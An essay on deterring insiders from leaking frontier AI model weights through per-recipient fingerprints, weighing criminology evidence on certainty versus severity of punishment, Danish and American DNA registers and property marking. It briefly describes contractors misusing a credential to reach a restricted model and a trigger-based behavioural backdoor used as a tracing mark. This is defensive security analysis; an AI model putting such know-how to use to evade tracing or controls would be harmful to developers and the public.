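# Deterring insider leaks of AI model weights through certainty of identification

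## Who can leak model weights, and what a marked copy is meant to do

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They set the strength of the connections in its neural network and together determine how the model responds to any input. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a single terabyte-sized file. Anyone who has such a file can run and alter the model without its developer.

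Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai among those whose frontier models anyone could download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models closed, but they have to give some people access, and any of those people might copy the file and publish it. One proposed deterrent is to give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that the developer can tell whose copy was leaked.

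### Why a leak is permanent

Running a copy of a frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Once the weights are public, copies spread to machines the developer does not control, and the developer cannot get them back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

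The file also lacks some of the safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network with its architecture and weights, from the system that a company builds around it. Anthropic's public products include classifiers, which check what goes into and comes out of the model and block prohibited requests. These classifiers are part of the system, so a person with only a copy of the weights does not run them. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen closed weights carry similar risks to weights that developers publish deliberately, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and that closed models are on average more capable.

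This makes deterrence more important than usual. A court can order a thief to return a painting, but punishing someone who has published model weights doesn't recover them, so the threat of punishment can help only by preventing the leak.

### The people with access

An insider is anyone with authorised access to the weights, whether employee, contractor, research partner or early customer. The form of that access matters for marking. A person may have a separate file or may work on a copy shared with colleagues, and many people use a model without having access to its weights.

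Employees are the largest group of people who could leak model weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams contribute to training it. Public head counts are hard to find. As a remedy, the paper describes "least privilege", under which only people who need access get it, and only for as long as they need it, while a dedicated team supervises who can reach what. According to RAND, most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can route them through an interface that resists copying. Far more employees may therefore work with a model every day than could take its weights.

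Reporting on OpenAI shows that a company can treat its research and its weights differently. In a Reuters story carried by NDTV in late 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described a single large code repository where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict controls. The complaints were therefore about access to research information, and the assurance about the weights comes from OpenAI itself.

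If forty engineers load the same file from a shared server, a mark in that file identifies the server but not which engineer leaked the weights. To identify the engineer, the developer would have to produce a newly marked copy each time somebody exported the weights or read them in full.

Contractors are numerous, but most have no access to weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of that month, estimates that Anthropic's human-feedback vendors had roughly 50,000 workers, whom only the vendors had vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a handful of people working for data-labelling firms had exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used it to access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic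 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights. A mark in the weights would have made no difference, because these contractors used the model without ever holding the file.

Hosting staff are a borderline case because Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so technicians at those companies may work close to the machines without authority to open the weights. A critic's post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at those three companies. A copy taken from a host's machines could at best carry the host's mark, which would not identify the individual technician.

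Outside researchers and evaluators sometimes get access close to that of employees. The Future of Life Institute records that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received employee-level access at Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with models that have reduced safeguards, and that it had asked every such organisation to commit to a set of best practices. Neither document shows that these outsiders could copy the weights. The proposal fits best where an early customer or research partner receives the weights to run on its own machines, because the developer can then mark each recipient's copy separately. But the recipient is often an organisation with employees of its own.

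Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on the company's model weights. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, network limits slow down large transfers, and a central system logs activity and looks for anomalies. The report says these protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by access rather than skill, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request it for a limited time. A marked copy is meant to deter nearly the same group. According to the commentary on the August report, the exclusion still stood then, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar.

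Other assessments are slightly more favorable. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, a standard for disrupting criminal syndicates and insider threats. This rating is consistent with Anthropic's account only if the insiders whom level 3 stops are mostly those without standing access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers have committed to protecting against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

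### Leakers, spies and whistleblowers

Insiders differ in motive as well as access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary. A leaker is an insider who passes weights to the public or an unauthorised party, for whatever reason. An ideological leaker does so because they believe it is right, not for money, status or revenge.

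Where a leaked file goes matters for marking at least as much as the leaker's motive. A leaker who publishes the weights lets anyone download them, including the developer. A spy delivers them secretly to a government or another client, and the delivery is most valuable if the developer never notices. A former Google employee, convicted by an American jury in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China, had taken thousands of pages of confidential information. An employee who takes weights to a rival falls between the publisher and the spy, since the rival may build a public product on them while keeping the file hidden.

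A developer can examine a mark only if it can access the leaked model. *BlackCATT* (2026), a paper on tracing leaks among organisations that train a model together, observes that most existing methods need full access to the suspicious copy, and that a thief is unlikely to let anyone inspect the weights. Marked copies are therefore much more useful against leakers who publish the weights, since the developer can then inspect them, than against spies who keep them private.

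A whistleblower, by contrast, reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a court or a journalist. This usually takes documents and testimony, and rarely the weights. A whistleblower who believes that the company is hiding a danger might also publish the weights in protest. But that would give the public the dangerous model and very little evidence of who concealed the danger, and the law may well treat publishing the weights differently from reporting wrongdoing.

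### What a per-recipient mark adds

A per-recipient mark is a hidden change to the weights, different in each copy, that shows whose copy a leaked file came from. Technical papers usually call this technique fingerprinting. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it as inserting unique identifiers into copies of a model given to different users, so that the owner can track unauthorised redistribution.

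An ownership mark is identical in every copy of a model. If a company sends a model to ten customers and the file turns up on a public website, the company can use the mark to show that the model is its own, but not to tell which customer's copy leaked. Per-recipient marks differ between copies, so the company can look up the customer who received the leaked one. *BlackCATT* also distinguishes proving ownership of a suspicious model from tracing the leak to the participant responsible, which is known as traitor tracing.

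A developer can put such a mark in broadly two places. One is the model's parameters. The developer slightly shifts some of them in a pattern unique to one recipient, records the pattern in a register, and later compares the leaked file with the register. According to the paper on image models, this typically needs no retraining for each new copy, which keeps the cost per recipient low.

The other place to put a mark is in the model's behaviour. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how an owner could attribute a leak to the authorised user responsible and to nobody else. In one version of the method, the owner prepares a set of trigger inputs and uses each user's secret key to assign that user's copy its own labels for them. The owner then feeds the triggers to the suspicious model and checks whose labels it returns. This kind of mark can work even when the owner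 can only send inputs to the model, for example when a rival runs the leaked copy inside a product and keeps the file private.

A mark does a different job from the access logs and file-transfer controls developers already have. Transfer limits and second-person approval are meant to prevent or interrupt copying, and they work the same way whatever the insider thinks of the risk of being caught. A log records who opened which file, but if many people had good reason to open it in the month before a leak, the investigator cannot tell from the log which of them leaked it. The log also stays on the developer's own systems, whereas a mark travels with the file, though it may not survive tampering. A mark identifies a copy, which does not always show who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026), another scheme for jointly trained models, links a fingerprint to the enrolled recipient but cannot distinguish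 a leak by that recipient from a leak by the server, which holds the same copy.

A mark also does not protect what people know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, examines the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, and an engineer can take much of it to a new employer without copying a file. It is also valuable, because as methods improved between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Someone who studies the weights can learn some of these methods, so a mark that deters people from copying weights protects the know-how slightly, but only from being learned that way.

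### The argument from certainty

Deterrence means that a person decides against an act because they fear the consequences. It therefore depends on perceived risk, which is how likely the person thinks they are to be caught. A mark can deter insiders only if they have heard of it, although a secret mark may still help to catch a leaker.

Criminologists separate three properties of a threatened penalty. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to being caught. Severity is how much the penalty costs the person who receives it. Swiftness is how soon the penalty follows the act. Certainty itself has several steps, which multiply:

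certainty of a penalty = P(identified) × P(apprehended, once identified) × P(penalised, once apprehended)

A per-recipient mark directly affects only the first factor, the chance of identification. Suppose, using invented numbers, that marking raises this chance from 20 to 80 per cent and that each of the later steps succeeds half the time. The certainty of a formal penalty then rises fourfold, from 5 to 20 per cent, but four in five leakers would still escape one. Identification may also harm a leaker without an arrest, because an employer can dismiss the person and a profession can shut them out.

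The case for marking each copy then rests on four premises:

1. Raising the certainty of being caught deters people more than making the penalty harsher.
2. This holds for insiders at AI developers as well as for the offenders whom criminologists have mostly studied.
3. Giving each recipient a marked copy raises the chance that the developer will identify the person who leaked it.
4. The insider believes that the chance is higher, and minds being identified.

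If all four are true, a developer will prevent more leaks by marking every copy and telling the recipients than by leaving the copies identical and threatening heavier penalties.

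## Why certainty of being caught deters more than a harsher penalty

The first premise is that certainty deters more than severity. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian reformer, argued in 1764 that a moderate punishment people are sure to suffer makes a stronger impression than a cruel one they may escape. According to *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, a paper that disputes this ranking, he was reacting to penalties that were severe but haphazardly applied. Most later researchers have agreed with him. Tyler (2024), summarising the literature, ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules.

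The standard economic model of crime does not predict that certainty of being caught deters cautious people more than a harsher penalty does. Most of the evidence that certainty deters more comes from police patrols, which work differently from a mark in a file.

### What Becker's model predicts

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

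expected utility = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here p is the chance of punishment, f is the penalty converted into money, and Y is the gain from the offence, which includes satisfaction as well as cash. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. To see which matters more, raise each by one per cent:

- One per cent more certainty lowers expected utility by 0.01 × p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)].
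- One per cent more severity lowers it by about 0.01 × p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′(Y − f) is the value of one more dollar to someone who has already paid the penalty.

Dividing both by 0.01 × p × f shows that certainty deters more only if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of the dollars the penalty takes away. The right side is the value of a dollar to the person after the penalty. Most people value a dollar more when they have fewer (economists call them risk-averse), so for them the right side is larger and severity deters more. For a person indifferent to risk, the two sides are equal. The inequality holds only for someone who values each extra dollar more than the last, which in this model means someone who likes risk.

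In an invented example, an offender's income Y is 100, the penalty f is 64, and utility is the square root of money. The penalty cuts utility from 10 to 6. A one per cent increase in p, the probability of being caught, then lowers the offender's expected utility by 0.04p, while a one per cent increase in f lowers it by about 0.053p, a third more.

Experienced judges believed that raising the chance of being caught deters more crime than raising the penalty, and early statistical work supported them. Becker accepted this evidence and concluded that offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

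A well-paid engineer with company shares and a career to protect is probably risk-averse, and Becker's model predicts that a harsher penalty deters such a person more than a higher chance of being caught. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) makes the same point by holding the expected sentence constant. A risk-averse person then finds crime less attractive when the sentence is longer and the chance of serving it is smaller. Since catching people is expensive, the model implies that punishment should be rare but very heavy. An AI developer who followed this reasoning might skip the identifying marks and threaten leakers with ruinous penalties instead.

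That comparison is between equal percentage changes, but the changes a developer can actually make differ in size. In the invented example from the previous section, marking raised the chance of identification fourfold, from 20 to 80 per cent. Nobody could easily quadruple a penalty that already includes the loss of a career and perhaps prison. Becker notes that prison costs more to people who could earn more outside it, so a well-paid leaker already faces a high penalty, f. Even a cautious employee might therefore respond more to marking than to any increase in the penalty that a developer could arrange.

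### Why longer sentences add little

Much of the early evidence for the first premise was poor. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states, measuring certainty as prison admissions per reported crime and severity as the typical time served. They usually found that crime was lower where certainty was higher, but found no consistent pattern for severity.

Durlauf and Nagin explain why such results can mislead. Crime affects punishment as well as the other way round, for instance when a crime wave fills the prisons. Errors in counting crime also create a false link between certainty and crime rates. Suppose a state has 1,000 burglaries and sends 100 burglars to prison, but the police record only 800 burglaries. The crime rate then looks a fifth lower than it is, and the certainty of prison looks like 12.5 per cent instead of 10. A researcher comparing this state with others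 could wrongly conclude that certainty had reduced crime.

Studies in the 1990s followed states over time but related crime to the total number of prisoners, which depends on both the certainty and the severity of punishment. This measure also mixes deterrence with incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping offenders locked up.

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore relies on a handful of studies with better designs, five of which he describes in *Deterrence*. In one, David Lee and Justin McCrary used individual crime histories from Florida, where offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18 and face much heavier punishment. If the heavier punishment deterred them, offending should drop abruptly at 18. They found a very small drop that was far from statistically significant.

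Harsher punishment did deter some crime under California's "three strikes" law, which imposed a prison sentence of 25 years or more for a third conviction. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two convictions for qualifying crimes with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were alike in age, race and time already spent in prison, but only the first faced the third-strike sentence if convicted again. Its arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower. However, Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

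Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with criminal records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and Richmond with cities that had had similar trends. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

Nagin concludes that longer sentences have diminishing returns. A short prison term may deter a good deal more than none, but lengthening an already long term adds little or no deterrence. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work by the research agency of the US Justice Department, also says that short sentences may deter.

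The weak evidence that harsher penalties deter crime therefore mostly concerns adding years to sentences that were already long. It gives a developer reason to doubt the value of lobbying for twenty-year terms instead of ten, but it does not suggest that a leaker's penalty hardly matters. Where prosecutors show no interest in leaks, the first real penalty could make a large difference.

### What more police do to crime

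The better evidence that certainty deters comes from changes in policing. Nagin finds abrupt changes the most convincing because their cause is unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. The smaller change in fraud matters for insider leaks because a person who copies files at a desk has more in common with a fraudster than with a street robber.

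Modern studies agree that putting more police on the streets reduces crime. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the American terrorism alert rose to "high" four times, and each time Washington reportedly increased police numbers around the National Mall by about 50 per cent. Crime there fell by a statistically significant amount. In a randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled police patrols at some high-crime locations and left patrols at others unchanged. Calls to the police about crime fell by between 6 and 13 per cent at the locations with extra patrols.

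Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, measured the effect of police numbers on crime in 242 American cities from 1960 to 2010. Official counts of police officers contain large errors. For example, FBI data gave New York 28,614 officers in 2003, while the department's own records gave 36,700. If the data wrongly show a quarter of a force leaving and returning within two years, crime barely changes in response, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that police have little effect. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for these errors by comparing the FBI's figures with an independent Census Bureau survey of the same cities. The corrected effects were four or five times larger than earlier estimates of the same type.

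They report the results as elasticities, the percentage change in crime that follows a one per cent rise in police numbers:

| Crime | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Murder | −0.67 |
| Robbery | −0.56 |
| Motor vehicle theft | −0.34 |
| Burglary | −0.23 |
| All violent crime | −0.34 |
| All property crime | −0.17 |

Ten per cent more police means roughly 6.7 per cent fewer murders, 5.6 per cent fewer robberies and 2.3 per cent fewer burglaries. The murder figure is uncertain, with a margin of 4.8 percentage points either way. Burglary, a property crime and the closest of the three to taking a file, falls the least.

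These numbers measure how crime responds to the number of officers, not to the certainty of capture, and converting them requires knowing how much each officer raises the chance of capture. McCrary (2018), in a memo on this research, asks whether the police elasticity reflects deterrence, incapacitation or both, and stresses that it describes the short run. The first premise also depends on comparing two bodies of research, one on sentences and one on police, that measure effects in different units. The contrast between them is consistent enough to take seriously, but it does not show how much more certainty deters than a harsher penalty.

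### Which part of certainty matters

Nagin corrected Beccaria's principle after reviewing the evidence. The certainty of punishment for an ordinary crime, like the chance that a leaker is penalised, is the product of several probabilities. Nagin lists four, which are the probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction. Raising any one of these by ten per cent raises the product by ten per cent, but people need not respond equally to each change, because each stage does its own harm to the accused. An arrest can ruin a reputation even if the prosecutor drops the case. Nearly all the evidence concerns apprehension, so Nagin's version of the principle is that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the legal consequences. NIJ reports no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

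Another of Nagin's five studies fits this narrower principle. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans and found that when young men reached the age at which adult courts take over, they raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by an average of 5.2 percentage points. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. They had noticed a rise in the certainty of jail, but the police were no more likely to catch them than before.

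A mark acts at the start of the chain, so the correction supports the case for marked copies, but only to the extent that identifying a leaker leads to catching them. Apprehension in the police research combines identifying the culprit and taking them into custody, which can happen separately after a leak. An officer who seizes a burglar at a window has him in custody, even without knowing his name. A developer who reads a mark has at most a name, possibly that of a company, and the person may be in another country. The gap between identification and custody is small for an employee who lives near the office under their own name, but it may be wide for a contractor abroad, in which case the evidence on apprehension applies only in part.

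### Patrols and detectives

Nagin also distinguishes two ways police deter crime. As "sentinels", they deter by being present, as when a robber sees an officer on the corner and walks on. As "apprehension agents", they catch offenders after the crime, and the prospect of capture may deter others. He believes most of the deterrence from policing comes from the sentinel role, and he finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters anyone.

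Marking copies resembles detective work because it becomes useful only after a leak. Requiring a second person's approval and limiting large transfers are closer to patrolling, so the police studies support those controls more directly than they support marking.

An insider who knows about the mark may still think of it when copying the weights, much as a robber thinks about the patrol. But unlike the robber, who can see the officer, the insider has to remember a warning and believe it.

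There is little evidence either way on whether catching offenders after the crime deters others. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls did not test deterrence directly, but they found that police who arrived faster did not catch more offenders, probably because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. Nagin thinks that better investigations probably do not raise the risk of capture much either. If a method leaves the chance of capture unchanged, we can infer little from its failure to deter about a method that multiplies that chance. DNA registers may multiply it, and a Danish study of one comes much closer to testing what a mark would do.

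### Why certainty might matter more, even to cautious people

Becker inferred from the ranking of certainty above severity that offenders like risk. Several other explanations don't require that assumption, and they matter for AI staff because they could make the first premise true of careful people too.

Nagin's own explanation is informal sanctions, the losses that other people impose without a court. Family and friends may condemn someone who is arrested, and that person may lose a job and social standing whatever a judge later decides. These losses can far outweigh the sentence, and they depend much more on being caught than on the sentence's length. The criminologists Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the resulting deterrent "fear of arrest".

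Becker's formula can accommodate this if the total penalty is split into an informal part s, which follows from being caught, and a formal part f, which a court sets. More certainty raises the expected loss of both, while a harsher sentence raises only f. Suppose the risk-averse offender from the earlier example, who stood to lose 64 out of 100, would lose 48 informally and only 16 through the court. One per cent more certainty still lowers expected utility by 0.04p, but a one per cent harsher sentence now lowers it by only about 0.013p. Certainty is now three times as effective as severity, even though the offender's risk aversion has not changed.

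This is the best reason to expect the first premise to hold for engineers, who may lose more from dismissal and a ruined reputation than from a court's sentence. But it depends on other people condemning the leak. An insider whose friends and future employers would approve of it has a small s, and so has less reason to fear identification.

*Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that when offenders may forfeit their gains or fail in the attempt, they need not like risk to be deterred more by certainty than by severity. A thief who is caught loses the loot as well as facing the penalty. An insider who sold weights could lose the payment, but one who wanted to make the weights public would still have achieved that, because no court can recall the file.

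People also discount the future. Suppose someone gives each later year in prison 10 per cent less weight than the year before. Doubling a ten-year sentence then makes it only about 35 per cent worse in that person's eyes, because the second decade is so far away. Doubling the chance of serving the original ten years doubles the expected penalty. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* makes a related argument about offenders who discount future monetary benefits. Nagin observes, however, that although it is always better to put off a fine, a rational person might want to get a prison term over with. He also notes that researchers have studied swiftness far less than certainty or severity.

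The simplest explanation is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as NIJ reports. Raising a maximum sentence may therefore not affect their thinking, while a police officer in uniform is easy to notice. Ignorance can't fully explain the difference, since the young men Hjalmarsson studied did notice that jail had become more likely. It is also the cause a developer could most easily remove, by telling each recipient what would happen to a leaker. But the developer would have to tell them about the mark too, because it is as invisible as a sentencing law.

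### When the penalty is trivial

Silvia Mendes and Michael McDonald object that researchers have pushed the ranking too far. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, start from the expected cost of a crime:

expected cost = arrest rate × conviction rate × average sentence

With an arrest rate of 40 per cent, a conviction rate of 50 per cent and an average sentence of ten years, an offender can expect two years in prison on average. If any of these is zero, the expected sentence is also zero. Severity therefore matters too, because certain arrest would deter nobody if no punishment followed.

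Mendes and McDonald blame statistical methods for the impression that severity has little deterrent effect. Many studies add the effects of arrest, conviction and sentence together, as if an extra year in prison would deter equally whether courts convicted one offender in a hundred or nine in ten. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Analyses that added the terms almost never found an effect of severity, while those that multiplied them usually did. Of the 39 analyses, 28 fitted this pattern. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* also argues that certainty's larger measured effect may be a product of how researchers set up their equations. It quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

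Nagin accepts that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant. In the fifth study he reviews, a randomised trial, David Weisburd and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well. Weisburd's team called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin remarks that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. People paid because the consequence was nearly certain and unpleasant enough to outweigh what they gained by not paying, and it did not have to be harsh to do so.

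The multiplication argument does not justify long sentences. It proves that a penalty of zero cannot deter, but not that twenty years deter much more than ten. Project Exile and the Florida birthdays suggest that longer sentences have little or no extra deterrent effect. Mendes and McDonald's reanalysis used a data set from 1983, so it does not address the later, better-designed studies. Tullock's criminal would also have to ignore everything that happens between arrest and sentence, including the loss of his job, which is ten times as likely in the first of Tullock's cases as in the second.

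A developer that marks its weights also needs a penalty for leaking them, though a moderate one may be enough. Losing a senior job and the prospect of another would probably deter most employees, even without a trial. But a contractor in the last week of a short contract, living where no court would take up the case, could be certain of being identified and still have very little to lose.

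## Deterrence by later identification: DNA registers and marked property

DNA registers and property marking resemble a per-recipient mark more closely than police patrols do, because they threaten offenders with being traced afterwards. A DNA register lets police match a trace left at a crime scene to someone whose DNA they already hold. Property marking lets them match a stolen television to the house it came from.

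DNA identifies the offender, as a per-recipient mark is meant to identify the leaker. A postcode written on a television is more like an ownership mark, because it identifies only the owner and the police still have to find the thief.

### The Danish DNA register

*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) uses a change in Danish law to measure how people behave once the police hold their DNA. Denmark set up its register in 2000, but at first police could add only suspects in serious crimes such as murder and rape, and only when the DNA was essential to the case. In May 2005 a new law extended the register to anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more, which brought in burglary and simple assault. The law also dropped the condition that the DNA be essential and let police officers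 take the samples themselves. Summer holidays delayed the rollout until October. By then the police were registering almost 40 per cent of the people they charged, up from 4 per cent in May.

Anker and colleagues studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 whom the police had charged in the two years before the summer of 2005 or the two years after it. They compared the men by date of charge rather than by whether they were registered, because the police tend to register people suspected of worse crimes. Men charged just before and just after that summer had much the same age, income and criminal record, so one would have expected them to reoffend equally often. But the later group was 35 percentage points more likely to be on the register.

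Allowing for existing trends, the share of men with a new conviction within a year was about 2.3 percentage points lower after the reform. The reform added only about 35 in every 100 men to the register. If registration caused the whole fall, it lowered reconviction among those 35 by about 6.5 points (2.3 / 0.35), which is 42 per cent of the pre-reform rate of 15.3 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the date of the charge affected reoffending only by changing the chance of registration. As a check, Anker and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, and found an effect only in the real one. Reported burglaries across the country also fell by 5 to 10 per cent after the reform, as one would expect if registered men were committing fewer crimes and not just hiding them better.

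The effect looks weaker over a longer period. Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within three years by 4.7 percentage points, from a base of 37.5 per cent, and the statistical evidence for this is marginal. Registered men may have stopped worrying about their DNA, or the two groups may have become more alike because unregistered men who reoffended were likely to be added to the register, which would have happened even if the fear of a match never faded.

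### Separating deterrence from detection

Conviction records include only the crimes that police solve. A DNA register that helps police solve more crimes therefore adds convictions while it prevents offences, and the two effects partly cancel out in the records.

Anker and colleagues used the delay in laboratory analysis to separate deterrence from better detection. The police could expect to wait about four weeks for the analysis of a DNA sample, so if they charged someone within three weeks of a crime, a match in the register almost certainly hadn't led them to him. A drop in these fast charges must mean that registered men were committing fewer crimes. Slower charges reflect both deterrence and better detection.

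Over three years, registration reduced convictions for crimes solved within three weeks by about 0.13 per man. Police normally solved about a quarter of crimes that quickly, so this implies about 0.52 fewer crimes per man, a 32 per cent fall from the estimated 1.63 without registration.

If registration had only deterred crime, convictions from slow charges would have fallen as well, by about 0.08 per man. They hardly changed. The register must have helped police solve about 0.08 additional crimes per man, enough to make up for the crimes that no longer happened. Set against 1.63 crimes, this raises the share solved by a little under 5 percentage points, from a starting level of 40 per cent, or by about 12 per cent. The elasticity of crime with respect to detection is then

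−32% / 12% ≈ −2.7

A one per cent rise in the chance of detection went with a 2.7 per cent fall in crime. Anker and colleagues report a gain in detection of 3 to 4 percentage points, based on whether a man committed any new crime. The 2.7 per cent figure is based on the number of crimes, for which the gain in detection is slightly larger.

Chalfin and McCrary's elasticities for police numbers are much smaller than the Danish figure, probably because hiring one per cent more officers raises the chance of detection by less than one per cent. The Danish figure is more useful for judging a mark's deterrent effect because it relates crime directly to the chance of detection.

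The estimate still relates crime to the actual chance of detection, while offenders respond to the chance they perceive. A man who has just given a DNA sample and has watched a lot of crime drama may think his risk of capture has doubled when it has risen by an eighth. Anker and colleagues accept that in such a case their elasticity would not measure the response to a correctly perceived risk. The estimate also assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the two responses differed by 20 per cent, the elasticity would be about −2.4 or −2.9, so this assumption matters much less than the assumption that offenders perceive the risk correctly.

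### Who responded most

DNA registration reduced reoffending most, in relative terms, among men facing their first charge. Normally, 7 per cent of them would have had a new conviction within a year, and registration cut that rate by 71 per cent. Among men with earlier charges, the rate was 23 per cent and the cut was 30 per cent. The effect was concentrated among men aged 18 to 23 and was large for fathers and men charged with violence.

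The strong response of first-time offenders is encouraging for a developer, whose staff mostly have no criminal record. But these men averaged 11 years of schooling and an annual income of about $17,500, and the police had already charged all of them with a crime. Anker and colleagues warn against extending their results to the whole population.

Fear of a DNA match may not explain all of the longer-term effect either. Registered men aged 24 to 30 were employed for about four more months over the following four years, and younger ones spent more time in education. A man deterred by the register for a year may stay out of trouble afterwards because he has a job.

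### Registers in the United States

Doleac (2016), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, studied seven American states that had gradually extended their DNA requirements to more kinds of convict. She compared men released from prison up to a year before each extension with men released up to a year after it. The requirement to give DNA made serious violent offenders 4.5 percentage points less likely to have a new conviction within five years, a fall of 17 per cent. For serious property offenders the fall was 2.4 points, or 6 per cent, but it halved and was no longer statistically significant when she controlled for the month of release.

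Doleac could not separate a DNA register's deterrent effect from its effect on detection. Since a register should lead to more convictions among those who reoffend, she treats her figures as minimum estimates of the deterrent effect.

Her results also changed between versions. In an earlier draft, Doleac (2012) reported that men convicted of aggravated assault were 23.4 per cent more likely to have a new conviction within three years if they were in the database. She concluded that the register caught more of them than it deterred. The later version, which found a large fall, covers all serious violent offenders and follows them for five years. Both results could be right, but the direction of the effect can depend on the group and period chosen. The Danish study therefore deserves more weight, because its design can separate deterrence from detection. In Popular Science's *DNA databases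 may deter criminals, but at what cost?*, Doleac said she had started out thinking that the databases did not deter, so she was not looking for the result she reached.

She also compared crime rates across states from 2000 to 2010. Larger databases reduced every type of serious crime except burglary. Doleac suggests that this is partly because police rarely collected or analysed DNA from burglaries, as crime laboratories prioritised violent crime. If that is right, being traceable in principle was not enough to deter burglars. Marking model weights might likewise fail to deter insiders if the developer never searches for leaked copies.

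Adding a profile to a DNA register cost less than $40. Doleac estimated that preventing one serious offence cost under $600 with DNA registers and about $7,600 with longer sentences. The estimate is rough, since her 2012 draft put the cost of prevention by DNA at $70, but even the $600 figure supports spending on more certain identification before longer sentences.

Public sex offender registers have been less effective. Doleac cites three studies that found they did not reduce reoffending by the people listed, possibly because stigma made it hard for them to return to ordinary life. A DNA register avoids this problem because it is private. A mark should avoid it too, particularly if every recipient gets one, because then it singles nobody out as a suspect.

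### Marked televisions in South Wales

The evidence on property marking goes back further than the evidence on DNA registers but is much less convincing. Laycock (1985) began *Property Marking*, a study for the British Home Office, by describing earlier projects abroad. In American schemes of the 1970s called Operation Identification, people marked their valuables and put up signs telling burglars so. Burglaries of participating homes fell by 33 per cent in Seattle and 25 per cent in St Louis. But citywide burglary did not fall in either place, and marking did not lead to more arrests, help return more goods or make stolen goods noticeably harder to sell. A Swedish scheme covering about 3,500 houses near Stockholm did not reduce burglary even for those who joined.

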